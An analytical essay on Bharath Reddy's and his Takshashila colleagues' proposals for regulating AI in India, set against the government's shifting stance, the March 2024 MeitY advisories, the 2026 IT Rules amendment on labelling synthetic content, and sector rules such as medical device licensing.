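# Bharath Reddy on how India should regulate artificial intelligence

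## Who Bharath Reddy is and what India has to decide

Bharath Reddy is a technology policy researcher at the Takshashila Institution, a public policy centre in Bengaluru. Since 2023 he has written, mostly with colleagues, about how India should govern artificial intelligence (AI). The main question is whether India needs a law specifically for AI or can rely on existing laws, the regulators of particular industries and companies' own promises. The Indian government has changed its position more than once in that time.

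Before moving into policy, Reddy spent twelve years as a telecommunications engineer, according to his Takshashila Institution staff profile, *Bharath Reddy*. He built software for 4G LTE base stations, which link mobile phones to a network by radio. He did this work at two leading Indian telecom firms, according to his India's World contributor's note, *Bharath Reddy*. He is now an Associate Fellow in Takshashila's High-Tech Geopolitics Programme. He also manages and co-teaches the technology specialisation of its graduate certificate in public policy, as well as a course on the politics and policy of AI.

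Reddy's first papers at the Takshashila Institution were close to his previous work. The institution's *Research* page shows that in 2023 he wrote about an Indian mobile operating system and Open RAN, an approach that lets phone companies combine radio equipment from different makers. His first listed publication on AI governance is from November of that year.

Takshashila is a think tank and a school. The Australia India Institute's *Chats Over Chai* describes it as independent and names Nitin Pai, one of Reddy's co-authors on AI, as its co-founder and director. According to the institution's *Our Research Areas*, its High-Tech Geopolitics Programme studies the geopolitics of technology "from an Indian national interest perspective". A researcher who starts from that perspective will ask how an AI rule affects Indian industry and the country's dependence on foreign suppliers, as well as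 whom it protects from harm.

### The texts and their authors

Five texts carry most of what Reddy has argued about AI rules, and he wrote only two of them alone.

- *A Pathway to AI Governance* is a discussion document that Reddy, Pai and colleagues (2023) published in November 2023. Reddy and colleagues issued version 2.0 in June 2024. Both versions have the same five authors: Bharath Reddy, Nitin Pai, Rijesh Panicker, Satya S. Sahu and Sridhar Krishna.
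- *Building the Yard* is an essay that Reddy (2024) wrote alone for the Center for the Advanced Study of India (CASI) at the University of Pennsylvania, which published it in February 2024.
- *State of AI Governance, 2024* is a comparison of countries and companies by Reddy, Panicker and colleagues (2025), six authors in all. It came out in April 2025.
- *State of AI Governance, 2025* is the second report in that series, by Goswami, Reddy and colleagues (2026). It has five authors and dates from February 2026.
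- *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* is a blog post of 31 July 2026 by Reddy (2026) alone.

The joint texts do not identify who wrote which passage, so their claims can only be attributed to all the authors together. The two solo pieces give limited evidence of Reddy's own views. He says in the CASI essay that it builds on the Pathway document, so it is good evidence that he stands behind the points it repeats but poor evidence of a separate view. The 2026 post is short and mostly about the major powers rather than Indian law. Shobhankita Reddy, a co-author of the second *State of AI Governance* report, is a different person.

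### Four ways to regulate

A dedicated AI law is a single statute that covers AI in every industry, such as the European Union's AI Act. According to the Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2024* (2025), the Act sorts AI systems into four classes of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal) and sets duties for each. It also requires the EU and its member states to set up institutions to enforce it, so a country that copies the Act would have to pay for similar institutions.

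Under sector rules, each field's regulator governs the use of AI in that field. In India the obvious candidate is the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, which formed a panel to review AI in finance, identify the risks and recommend a compliance framework. In health, the Indian Council of Medical Research has ethical guidelines for developing and deploying AI. The Takshashila Institution report treats these guidelines as part of a voluntary framework, so they are a better example of where sector rules might develop than of what binding rules look like.

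Risk-based rules get stricter as the possible harm grows. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, a definition they take from an international group of scientists. The United States has some risk-based rules but no general AI statute. According to the Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), federal agencies must apply risk management standards when they use AI in government systems identified as high-risk.

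Under self-regulation, companies set their own standards and check their own compliance, and the law imposes no penalty if they fall short. Microsoft adopted six ethical principles for AI in 2018, among them fairness and accountability, and turned them into internal policies that include a standard for its engineering teams. The weak point of self-regulation is verification. In a report comparing eight companies, the Takshashila Institution could not tell how much meaningful outside scrutiny such efforts receive.

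These options overlap. The EU's AI Act is both a dedicated law and a risk-based one. A banking regulator could also regulate by risk and set much stricter rules for a model that refuses loans than for a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours. Voluntary promises can exist alongside binding law. Under the EU's AI Pact, companies pledge to adopt transparency measures before the AI Act's legal deadline. A risk-based approach determines how strict a rule should be in a given case, but not who writes the rule or whether anyone can enforce it. Someone can therefore call for risk-based regulation in India without saying whether the country needs an AI law.

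On that last point, there was more agreement in India in 2024 than the amount of debate suggested. In a study for the think tank Carnegie India, Mohanty and Sahu interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and held wider discussions over several months. They found broad agreement that India did not need a comprehensive AI law "at least for now", and that extra rules should target particular high-risk uses. None of the industry representatives they consulted wanted a separate law. Respondents disagreed about whether self-regulation would be enough, and about which binding rules India should introduce and when. One group of lawyers did want a separate law to deal with unintended harm as AI spread across the country.

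Seventeen anonymous interviews are limited evidence of a whole country's opinion, and the policy circle is small. Amlan Mohanty, the paper's first author, took part in a roundtable whose comments Reddy and colleagues acknowledge in version 2.0 of the Pathway document. Still, doubt about a comprehensive law was the common view in Indian policy circles, so holding it did not set Reddy apart.

In *A Framework for Governing Emerging Technologies*, Reddy and Naik (2025) adapt a procedure from the policy scholar Eugene Bardach to help governments choose how to regulate a technology. Officials first study the technology, the people it affects and the moral dilemmas it raises. Then they set an objective, which is often to correct a market failure such as a monopoly or harm to people outside a transaction. Finally, they compare policy instruments by their likely results and trade-offs.

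Reddy and Naik also warn that strict regulation can stifle a technology while its risks are still uncertain, and they expect the case for guardrails to strengthen as adoption grows. They discuss the "pacing problem", the delay between a technology's arrival and the rules for it. That delay is some reason to prefer instruments that a government can revise quickly. It does not show which of the four options is best, because a monopoly in AI chips and a biased medical tool are both policy problems but would fall to different regulators.

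### How India makes rules for technology companies

India already regulates online services, mainly through the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). Parliament amended the Act in 2008 to shield intermediaries from liability for what other people post. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* describes intermediaries as entities that store or transmit data on behalf of others. They include internet providers, search engines, online marketplaces and social media sites.

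Section 79 of the Act provides this protection. Its first clause, reproduced in UNODC's *Base de données sur la législation*, says that an intermediary "shall not be liable for any third party information" that it hosts or makes available. If a user uploads a faked video that defames a politician, the politician can sue the user, but the social network has a defence.

But the defence has conditions. One, in Indian Kanoon's *Section 79(2)(c) in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, is that the intermediary "observes due diligence" and follows any other guidelines the central government prescribes. Lawyers call this conditional protection a safe harbour.

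Much of the government's power over platforms comes from that condition. Parliament left the executive to define due diligence, which it did in rules issued in 2011 and then in the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, usually shortened to the IT Rules. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told Parliament in *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024) that platforms lose their section 79 protection if they fail in their duties under the rules, and can then face action or prosecution under any existing law. Those duties include acting quickly to remove prohibited misinformation and deepfakes. Someone must still bring a case under another law and win it, but large platforms host so much material that few would take the risk.

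Rules of this kind bind companies, and the government can change them without passing a new statute. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy, did so for AI-made content when it notified an amendment on 10 February 2026, to take effect ten days later, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content* (2026).

An advisory is a weaker instrument, in which a ministry tells companies how it expects them to meet duties they already have. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, but they can sound binding. In the best-known example, its March 2024 advisory on AI models, MeitY warned of penal consequences under the IT Act. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva says platforms complied to manage risk, although no provision expressly made their safe harbour depend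 on it.

MeitY has since tried to give its advice legal force. In March 2026 it published a draft rule that would require intermediaries to comply with its written advisories, clarifications, codes of practice and similar documents as part of due diligence. Each document would have to state its legal basis and scope and be consistent with the Act and the rules. A platform that ignored an advisory would put its safe harbour at risk, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's description of the amendments, reported by ThePrint, as "clarificatory and procedural in nature". Human Rights Watch objects in *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) that platforms would have to obey a range of documents issued by the executive, whereas at present they must act on a court order or a government notification.

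In August 2026 an official said MeitY might bring this one rule into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The ministry still uses advisories routinely. At the start of December it issued one calling on platforms to share government takedown notices with the affected users, Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported.

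These rules assume that a company carries other people's material. A chatbot composes its own answers, so it is far from obvious that they count as third-party information. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the Act's definitions were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI systems, and their paper recommends updating the categories to match how companies build and supply AI. Even among older businesses, there is dispute over which companies count as intermediaries. In September 2026 the government questioned whether Meta counts as one for the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, as Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) reported.

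### The government's position in April 2023

The debate that Reddy joined starts from a written reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, on 5 April 2023. In it, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for IT and telecommunications, said that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence". Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth* reports that he also acknowledged the dangers of biased decisions, privacy violations, opaque systems and unclear responsibility for harm. He proposed to address them by standardising responsible AI and promoting good practice.

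Two months later the ministry indicated that it would regulate AI through a proposed Digital India Act, a change that Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) calls a U-turn. Mohanty and Sahu attribute the wavering to differing views inside the government, where MeitY favoured a light touch and others wanted more intervention.

When a member of the upper house asked in December 2024 whether a law on the use of AI was coming, Vaishnaw did not say yes or no. He pointed to the IT Rules, the 2023 data protection statute and an advisory group working on a regulatory framework. MeitY chose non-binding guidelines in November 2025. The first version of the Pathway document came out two years before that, after the April statement and the promise of a Digital India Act.

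## A Pathway to AI Governance: rules for each layer of the supply chain

AI could improve schools, hospitals and public administration, especially in poorer countries. In the Pathway document, Reddy and colleagues start from the worry that these gains may never arrive if a few dominant companies control the inputs needed to build AI. In the CASI essay, Reddy also worries about the countries where those companies are based. On this view, governments should first keep AI production open to competitors. Rules about harmful uses come later in the argument and get much less space.

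### Why competition comes first

The argument is based on the four layers of the AI supply chain: data, computation, the models built with them, and the applications that run on those models. A company without access to one of these layers will struggle to compete, and some companies own several. Google has its own chips, sells cloud computing, trains models on data that rivals cannot get, and builds those models into its products. A start-up may therefore rent computing power from a company that sells a competing product.

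India is in a weak position in this supply chain because most of its AI companies build applications and depend on foreign cloud providers, and often on foreign models. The title of the CASI essay refers to an American policy of guarding critical technologies in a "small yard with a high fence", which keeps the key inputs under US control. Reddy concludes that India must find ways to keep its strategic autonomy, meaning that no other government could cut it off from these inputs.

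Reddy and colleagues set out five values to guide policy at every layer:

- Human flourishing covers better public services, and AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.
- Democracy means guarding against mass surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions.
- A stable global order means, in practice, diversified supplies of AI's building blocks and no adversary with an overwhelming military lead.
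- Competition should exist at each layer.
- Planetary sustainability means counting the energy and water that AI uses.

They do not rank these values, although the values can conflict. For example, a large national computing cluster would serve autonomy but use a lot of electricity. Competition is also an odd value to list, since it matters mostly as a means to the others.

### The proposals, layer by layer

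Reddy and colleagues hold that people own the personal data they generate and should decide who uses it. Their model for this is India's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a design for sharing data with the person's consent. In finance, DEPA already lets someone collect records from a bank, an insurer and a mutual fund and show them to a lender. Reddy and colleagues would extend it to other fields, so that a patient could pass fitness-tracker data to a doctor.

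Version 2.0 adds the concession that DEPA suits the use of AI models on a particular person's data, but not their training. Yet much of the authors' complaint about large platforms is that private data gives them an advantage in training. Consent-based sharing would leave most of that advantage in place.

Reddy and colleagues want governments to release datasets that taxpayers have paid for, such as the archives of the state broadcasters Doordarshan and All India Radio, which are rich in Indian languages. But government records often sit in separate databases, in formats that can't be used to train AI. They therefore propose a new body of data scientists and cybersecurity experts, working across all sectors, to draw up a data engineering plan, audit state entities and enforce data standards.

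The first version stated no limits on this body. Version 2.0 restricts it to non-personal data and to anonymised personal data that poses minimal risk to individuals. This is sensible, but people can sometimes be identified from anonymised records, so someone would have to judge what counts as minimal. The body's audits would cover the state's data, not companies' AI systems, so it would not be an AI regulator. The authors do not say which ministry would run it or what it could do to a department that ignored it.

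On computation, Reddy's main concern is cloud providers that compete with their own customers. They can lock customers in with restrictive contracts or high fees for moving data elsewhere. Reddy notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 65 percent of the world market, but does not object to that share in itself. In the CASI essay, he asks competition regulators, including India's, to watch for abuse.

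Reddy and colleagues also want some sovereign computing, meaning chips and data centres under Indian control, for military and government work, companies and universities. They acknowledge that a national cluster would still depend on one American supplier, Nvidia, which has over 90 percent of the market for the chips it would need, and that the chips would soon be out of date. They also note that India has no reliable measure of its existing computing capacity. For social and governance problems, they think small specialised models and a modest amount of computing would be enough.

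"A Pathway to AI Governance" describes Open Cloud Compute as promising. The project was launched in May 2024 to link many small data centres into one marketplace. The paper also warns that whoever runs the project could become a monopolist, and cites as a precedent the operator of India's UPI payments network, which limits how many transactions third-party apps may handle.

For models, the authors propose regular public grants to open-source projects, Indian or foreign. In the first version, they claimed that the benefits would "greatly outweigh the costs", but in the second they claim only that the benefits could justify the investment, which is easier to defend. They accept that fully open models make misuse harder to control. By July 2026, Reddy was citing the spread of capable models across thousands of deployers as one reason regulation is difficult. If the grants succeed in multiplying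 models and suppliers, they will add to that problem.

Reddy and colleagues propose rules about harm only at the application layer. They call for a risk-based framework that considers the type of AI system and the sector that will use it. It would be similar to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary US guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. Regular consultation and periodic reviews would keep the proposed framework up to date.

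### How AI might help a weak state

The authors hope AI can bring growth and also make up for the Indian state's shortage of money and skilled staff. They draw on Vijay Kelkar and Ajay Shah, economists and former civil servants who wrote *In Service of the Republic*, a 2019 book on Indian economic policy. Kelkar and Shah identify four features that make a government task hard: many transactions, wide discretion for officials, high stakes and secrecy. The same four appear in Carnegie India's *The Art and Science of Economic Policy in India* (2020), which summarises a seminar where Shah discussed the book. A tax office has all four. It handles huge numbers of returns, its officers choose which to question, a lot of money depends on the choice, and the files are confidential.

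Reddy and colleagues argue that AI could ease the first two. Software can check every return, and it can select suspicious ones by a fixed method, which leaves an officer less room to favour a friend or threaten an enemy. They do not claim that AI could do the same for stakes or secrecy.

This argument may well be Reddy's own contribution. It is missing from the first version, of November 2023, which compared AI's likely effect with the spread of digital payments. It appears in Reddy's solo essay of February 2024, and version 2.0, published in June, repeats it almost word for word. A co-author could still have drafted it for the revision.

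In an essay on building state institutions, Shah (2016) agrees that computer systems can sometimes remove discretion, but considers the stakes more important because they determine what an official can gain by cheating. In Shah's example, a parking space costs u rupees and the police catch a fraction p of the drivers who do not pay, so the fine needed to deter them is about F = u/p. If parking costs 10 rupees and the chance of being caught is 1 percent, the fine must be 1,000 rupees, and a driver who is caught would happily pay a policeman a bribe of 500 rupees to avoid it.

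The formula suggests a stronger argument than the one in the Pathway document. AI could also lower the stakes, at least for simple offences. If cameras with AI raised the chance of being caught to 10 percent, a fine of 100 rupees would be enough, and the possible bribe would shrink with it. There would be about ten times as many fines to process, but software does this kind of work well.

Tax is a harder case. Shah lists it among four areas where front-line officials have "inescapable discretion" and can gain thousands of times their wages by abusing it. Shah wrote before today's AI, which can take on more of an official's judgement than earlier software could, but some discretion would still move to whoever sets the system's thresholds or can override its results. An opaque model could also add to the secrecy. Reddy and colleagues call AI systems "powerful, opaque, and imperfect" when discussing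 the danger to democracy, but they do not apply that point to the argument about state capacity.

### One screening tool in all four layers

People at the authors' roundtable suggested that the state pay for open-source models where users need a service but cannot afford it, such as AI that screens for oral cancer. Reddy and colleagues mention this under the model layer but do not develop it. The application to the other layers below and the choice of tool are not theirs.

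In India, low-wage workers are the heaviest users of smokeless tobacco, a major cause of oral cancer, and a clinic visit can cost them much of a day's pay, according to *Formative research and design for a mobile health platform* (Isaacs, Birur and colleagues, 2026). More than half of cases are found at the most advanced stages. *Development and validation of an AI-based application for early detection* (Prabhune, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAYAAS, a tool that community health workers could use. A health worker uploads a photograph of the inside of a patient's mouth, and the software classifies it as normal or inflamed, premalignant, or cancerous.

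Data is the tightest constraint. The developers had 794 images from a specialist centre in South India and screening camps in two southern states, and they want more varied ones. A public dataset covering the whole country would help directly. The proposed data body could set standards for how clinics photograph and label lesions, provided the images were anonymised. Consent-based sharing would matter later, when a patient wanted to send a result to a hospital. Students and health workers told Isaacs and colleagues that privacy was one of their concerns about a similar app.

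Computing power hardly matters here because the finished model takes up about 95 megabytes, runs on a local machine and needs 0.9 seconds per image. A national cluster or cheaper cloud services would change little, which fits the authors' view that India's social problems call for small models.

At the model layer, open models are already available to build on. Prabhune and colleagues, for example, retrained DenseNet201, a freely available image-recognition network, on pictures of mouths. A public grant would therefore do more good if it paid for further training and for trials with patients.

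The tool's performance shows why the application layer needs rules. It classified 94 percent of test images correctly but recognised only 80 percent of the cancers. The paper also reports a specificity of 0.71, which would mean a false alarm for more than a quarter of healthy people and is hard to reconcile with the 94 percent. Prabhune and colleagues recommend large studies in real conditions. Under a framework like NIST's, the developers would look for such weaknesses and try to reduce them, but nobody could keep the tool out of clinics until they had.

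Indian medical device law does provide that power. The Medical Devices Rules of 2017 sort devices by risk into four classes, A to D, and the class determines the licensing requirements, according to Chambers, a legal publisher. In January 2026 the drug regulator, CDSCO, put AI software that detects cancer in medical images into Class C, for moderate to high risk (Saha, 2026, *AI-based cancer diagnostic software to come under Centre's regulatory oversight*). CDSCO's *Guidance document on Medical Device Software under MDR 2017* (2026) sets out the documents a maker needs for a licence and the duties that continue after sale. The examples of covered software include AI for cancer screening or triage, according to Conventus Law.

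PRAYAAS would therefore probably need a licence. MedDeviceGuide points out that the guidance creates no new control, because the powers come from the 2017 rules and an older statute. The 2017 rules were six years old when the Pathway document first appeared. Reddy and colleagues do not mention them, though the rules would have been a good Indian example of the risk-based, sector-specific regulation they were asking for.

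### The case against rules built on extreme risks

Reddy and colleagues are suspicious of rules designed to prevent catastrophe. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter with over 1,000 supporters. It asked developers for a six-month pause in training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Reddy and colleagues side with the critics Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who replied that the letter exaggerated hypothetical dangers and ignored real ones, including people's reliance on inaccurate tools and the concentration of power in a few companies.

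The authors were blunter when they invited comments on an Indian open-source forum. A reply on their behalf in that thread, the Takshashila Institution's *RFC*, calls existential risks and large-scale effects on jobs "not immediate concerns, given the current state of AI".

Reddy and colleagues are also wary of licensing. While describing a race to "lock in the early mover advantages", they mention that executives at Microsoft and OpenAI had called for a new agency to license the most powerful AI tools. Elsewhere they warn against regulatory capture, in which regulated companies bend the rules to their own benefit. They do not explain how licensing could favour large companies, but a licence that costs several million dollars is a small expense for Microsoft and may be unaffordable for a start-up or a volunteer project.

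This is a good reason to examine any licensing scheme closely, but it is weak evidence about the risks themselves, since a company can profit from a rule against a real danger. The suspicion also doesn't fit the pause letter very well, because its signatories asked the leading developers to stop. And the authors do not apply their own warning consistently. For cloud services, where they fear monopoly most, they suggest an industry-led body that would both set and enforce the codes of conduct. The idea comes from India's telecom regulator, but it would give the industry an obvious chance to shape the rules for its own benefit.

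The best reply to "A Pathway to AI Governance" is that rules for applications can come too late. Soon after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, supporters of tighter oversight argued in Lawfare that governments must regulate how companies develop and release the most advanced systems, as well as how people use them. Rules for applications cover a declared use, such as screening for cancer or approving loans. A general model can acquire a dangerous ability during training, before anyone has chosen a use for it, and criminals will not declare what they use it for.

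Events since 2024 have strengthened this reply. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who shares the worry about captured regulators, opposed California's AI bill SB 1047 in 2024. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ball supported its successor, SB 53, a year later after seeing what the new "reasoning" models could do. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and Reddy has since cited it as an event that led governments to consider oversight before release. *A Pathway to AI Governance* had already endorsed a list of real risks in 2023 that included near-term security. With Mythos, that risk came from the general abilities of a frontier model, which is what advocates of licensing had said they were worried about. The paper's dismissal was tied to the state of AI at the time, which has since changed.

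This does not mean that India should license AI models. Reddy expects Indian companies to have trouble building world-class models, partly because over 80 percent of the country's top AI researchers move abroad. A licence requirement for training such models would therefore apply to few firms in India, and it would not apply to developers in California. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 essay on AI policy, argues that governments should avoid overregulating now but build the expertise and legal authority to act later, because such institutions take years to create and a government that waits for certainty may run out of time. This approach addresses the Pathway document's concern about premature rules and takes account of the newer evidence. For India, it would mean having people who can test foreign models before banks and hospitals depend on them, which the Pathway document does not propose.

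### Is this a case against a dedicated AI law?

The document lacks detail on the points that matter most for regulation. Reddy and colleagues want stricter treatment for high-stakes applications but set no risk tiers, so a bank could not tell from their proposal whether its loan-scoring model counts as high-stakes. They name no regulator for applications and no penalty for anyone. They refer to "compliance" with the NIST framework, but that framework is voluntary. Unless some other rule applies, as it does for medical devices, the result would be close to self-regulation.

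None of this is an argument against a dedicated law. Reddy and colleagues recommend a "light-touch" approach only for cloud providers. Version 2.0 ends with seven open questions, on matters such as global harmonisation, government datasets and the loss of talent, none of them about a statute. Mohanty and Sahu, by contrast, made "Does India need new AI regulations?" a central question of their paper later that year. Version 2.0 also does not discuss MeitY's advisory on AI models, issued three months before it in March 2024.

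Some of the proposals might need legislation. A body that enforces standards on other parts of the state would need legal authority, and so would a general rule that people own the data they generate. Reddy ends the CASI essay by calling for "targeted policy measures tailored to each stage", which suggests several instruments rather than a single statute, though the wording allows either.

*A Pathway to AI Governance* could have made a stronger case against an ambitious law by applying Kelkar and Shah's four features to the regulation of AI, but it applies them only to what AI can do for the government. An official who decides whether a system is high-risk would have wide discretion, the company would have large sums at stake, and the file would contain trade secrets. Shah advises a weak state to begin with easy tasks and small penalties, and to take on harder ones only after it has managed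 those. By that standard, India should start with a few narrow rules that existing regulators can enforce and leave a general AI statute for later.

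## The March 2024 advisory on AI models and the labelling rules that followed

Until March 2024, MeitY's advice to companies about AI-made content mostly repeated the IT Rules. In November and December 2023, it issued advisories urging intermediaries to follow those rules on misinformation and deepfakes, according to Fox Mandal's *Under-Testing AI Models*. The advisory of 1 March 2024 added a requirement that platforms ask the government before offering certain AI models to the Indian public. MeitY dropped that requirement two weeks later but kept its advice on labelling. In 2026, it made labels compulsory for realistic AI-made pictures, video and sound.

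### The permission rule and its withdrawal

The first advisory applied to "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models, including the large language models behind chatbots. Platforms needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" to make such models available to Indian users, and had to label the output as possibly wrong. They also had to prevent bias, discrimination and threats to the electoral process, and to report within 15 days on what they had done, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024).

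MeitY issued the advisory just after a dispute with Google, with a general election due that spring. Google's chatbot, Gemini, had told a user that some experts considered Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, said the answer broke the IT Rules. *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models*, by the law firm JSA, links the advisory to this dispute.

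The advisory came out on a Friday. The following Monday, Chandrasekhar wrote on X that it was aimed at "significant" platforms and that start-ups would not need permission, ThePrint reported. But the minister's post did not change the advisory itself. The IT Rules define a significant social media intermediary as one with more than five million registered users in India. The advisory did not mention that threshold, as datenschutz notizen's *A Tale of Two Advisories* points out, and the threshold is awkward to apply to a company that offers a chatbot but runs no social network.

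MeitY issued a new advisory on 15 March that replaced the first.

| What MeitY asked of platforms | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Get government permission for under-tested or unreliable models | Yes | Dropped |
| Report to MeitY within 15 days | Yes | Dropped |
| Warn users that such models may give wrong answers | Yes | Kept |
| Put a label or permanent metadata on synthetic content that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake | Yes | Kept |
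| Prevent unlawful content, bias, discrimination and threats to elections | Yes | Kept |
| Tell users what happens if they share unlawful content | Yes | Kept |

MeitY withdrew the permission and reporting requirements but kept the rest of its advice. The second advisory was still in force in November 2024, according to Mohanty and Sahu.

### Objections to the first advisory

Companies could not tell which models the permission rule covered. MeitY did not define "under-testing" or "unreliable", and datenschutz notizen calls compliance "near untenable" for that reason. All large language models sometimes give false answers, so a strict reading required permission for every chatbot in India, while a loose one let a company declare its own model reliable and not seek permission. The IT Act and the IT Rules do not define "platform" either, according to Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts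 a New Regime for AI in India*.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Neither the Act nor the rules required anyone to get approval for an AI model, so there was no existing duty for MeitY to remind companies of. JSA raises this problem and notes that ministers said the advisory was not binding. Their statements offered company lawyers little reassurance, because the text demanded immediate compliance and threatened penalties.

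Founders and investors objected to the cost of the advisory. Pratik Desai, founder of the start-up Kisan AI, had been training a cheap model to recognise crop pests and diseases, and called the advisory "terrible and demotivating", according to The Wire. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Other critics warned of a "license-raj", a reference to the permit system that controlled much of Indian industry until the 1991 reforms.

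*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) reports that start-ups also feared the rule would favour big companies. A large company can keep a legal team in Delhi and wait months for an answer, while a start-up may run out of money. Chandrasekhar's exemption would have met this objection if MeitY had written it into the advisory. The fear was reasonable because MeitY had set no criteria for granting permission, although the critics had a commercial interest and the rule lasted only two weeks, too short a time to measure its effect on business.

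Nachiappan, writing for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, views the episode more favourably, arguing that issuing and then withdrawing the advisory showed the "nimbleness and agility" of India's approach. The argument has some merit, because Parliament would have needed far longer to repeal a bad statute, and MeitY responded to criticism within days.

Still, the government could easily have avoided the mistake with a short consultation, which would have revealed the undefined terms and the problem for start-ups before the advisory took effect. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, calls it a "rushed foray" into regulation, which seems more accurate. Mohanty and Sahu also report that an official suggested another agency was behind the first advisory. If so, the reversal may owe more to poor coordination within the government than to agility.

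### How the advisory compares with the Pathway document

Reddy is not known to have commented publicly on either advisory, and the objections above come from other people. His CASI essay appeared on 26 February 2024, four days before the first advisory, so it cannot be a response to it.

Reddy and colleagues describe the second advisory in *State of AI Governance, 2024*, without judging the permission rule it replaced. They write in the main text that the advisory recommends labels for deepfakes, but in the appendix that it requires them. The inconsistency is understandable, because MeitY phrased much of its advice as an order.

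Neither Reddy nor the co-authors compared the advisory with the Pathway document, so the comparison here is an inference. The document calls for rules that depend on the type of AI system and the sector that uses it, whereas MeitY's permission rule depended on how well tested a model was. Desai's pest detector would have needed permission during its trials, even if the worst likely result was a damaged crop. A lending app could have used a well-tested model to refuse thousands of loans without permission, although the advisory's separate duty to prevent discrimination would have applied.

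Careful testing makes harm from a model less likely, but the severity of any harm depends mostly on what people use the model for. A rule based only on testing therefore ignores severity, which is half of the usual definition of risk.

The permission rule also fits badly with the support for open-source projects and the suspicion of licences expressed in the document. A volunteer project that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no one in India to apply for permission. Officials deciding which models were "unreliable" would have had wide discretion over a high-stakes decision, a combination Kelkar and Shah warn about.

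The replacement advisory removed most of these problems. It still based its warning labels on how well a model had been tested, but adding a warning costs a start-up very little. Its advice on deepfakes also fits the document's aim of protecting democracy from disinformation.

### The prediction about content

In the April 2025 report, Reddy and five co-authors predicted with moderate confidence that India's regulation over the following year would focus on protecting the "information ecosystem" from content deemed harmful to the government or Indian society. They did not say in the forecast whether they would welcome such rules.

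In February 2026, Goswami and four colleagues judged that the prediction "has held true". Four of the five, including Reddy, had made it themselves. As evidence, they cited the amendment to the IT Rules on synthetically generated information, which they described as an attempt to limit the impact of misleading content. MeitY published a draft in October 2025, and the final rules have been in force since 20 February 2026.

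### What the labelling rules require

The rules define synthetically generated information as audio, images or video that someone has made or altered with a computer and that depicts a person or event in a way people could mistake for real. A faked video of a minister announcing that a bank has closed would qualify. The definition excludes routine editing that leaves the meaning intact, such as correcting colours or compressing a file, as well as ordinary documents and teaching materials made in good faith.

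The definition does not cover text on its own, so Gemini's written answer about Modi would not need a label under these rules, even though a row over that answer preceded the first advisory.

A service that lets people make synthetic content must label it prominently, or put a spoken notice at the start if it is audio. Where technically feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata, including a unique identifier, so that others can trace the content to the service that made it. It may not let users remove the label or the metadata. The draft required a visible label to cover at least 10 percent of an image, but MeitY dropped the fixed size from the final version.

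Some synthetic content is unlawful with or without a label, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and forged documents. Services must use technical measures to stop people from making or sharing it.

Large social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and add a label if it is. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content through fails in its due diligence and can lose its safe harbour. The government had also asked for labels and metadata in its March 2024 advisories, but a company broke no rule by ignoring that request.

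The amendment also shortens the deadlines for removing any unlawful content, whether or not AI made it. Platforms now have three hours to comply with a court order or government notice, down from 36. For intimate images posted without consent, they have two hours after a complaint, down from 24.

The labels will work best on people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. Someone planning a fraud can run an open model on a home computer, add no label and lie to the platform about the upload. The platform then has to detect the fake itself, and detection tools miss some fakes and flag some genuine content. China has similar rules, and Goswami and colleagues call the enforcement there weak, even though they credit the Chinese state with strong leverage over large platforms. India has no obvious reason to expect better results.

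### Did the prediction hold?

The claim about "regulatory focus" is mostly right. Goswami and colleagues list several other Indian measures from the same period. The securities regulator asked market participants to report their use of AI, the drug regulator issued its directive on medical software, the government brought in rules under the data protection statute, and MeitY published its AI guidelines. But the securities and drug measures each apply to a single sector, the data protection rules are not specifically about AI, and the guidelines are voluntary. The labelling rules are the only listed measure that is written for AI and binds companies across sectors. If "regulatory focus" means new binding rules of that kind, the claim is correct.

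The forecast was easy to make, however, because MeitY had already issued four advisories on deepfakes or misinformation between November 2023 and March 2024, and the trend only had to continue. The wording is also broad, since almost any rule about online content protects "Indian society" from something. A general statute on high-risk uses of AI would have proved the forecast wrong, but few people in Indian policy circles expected one.

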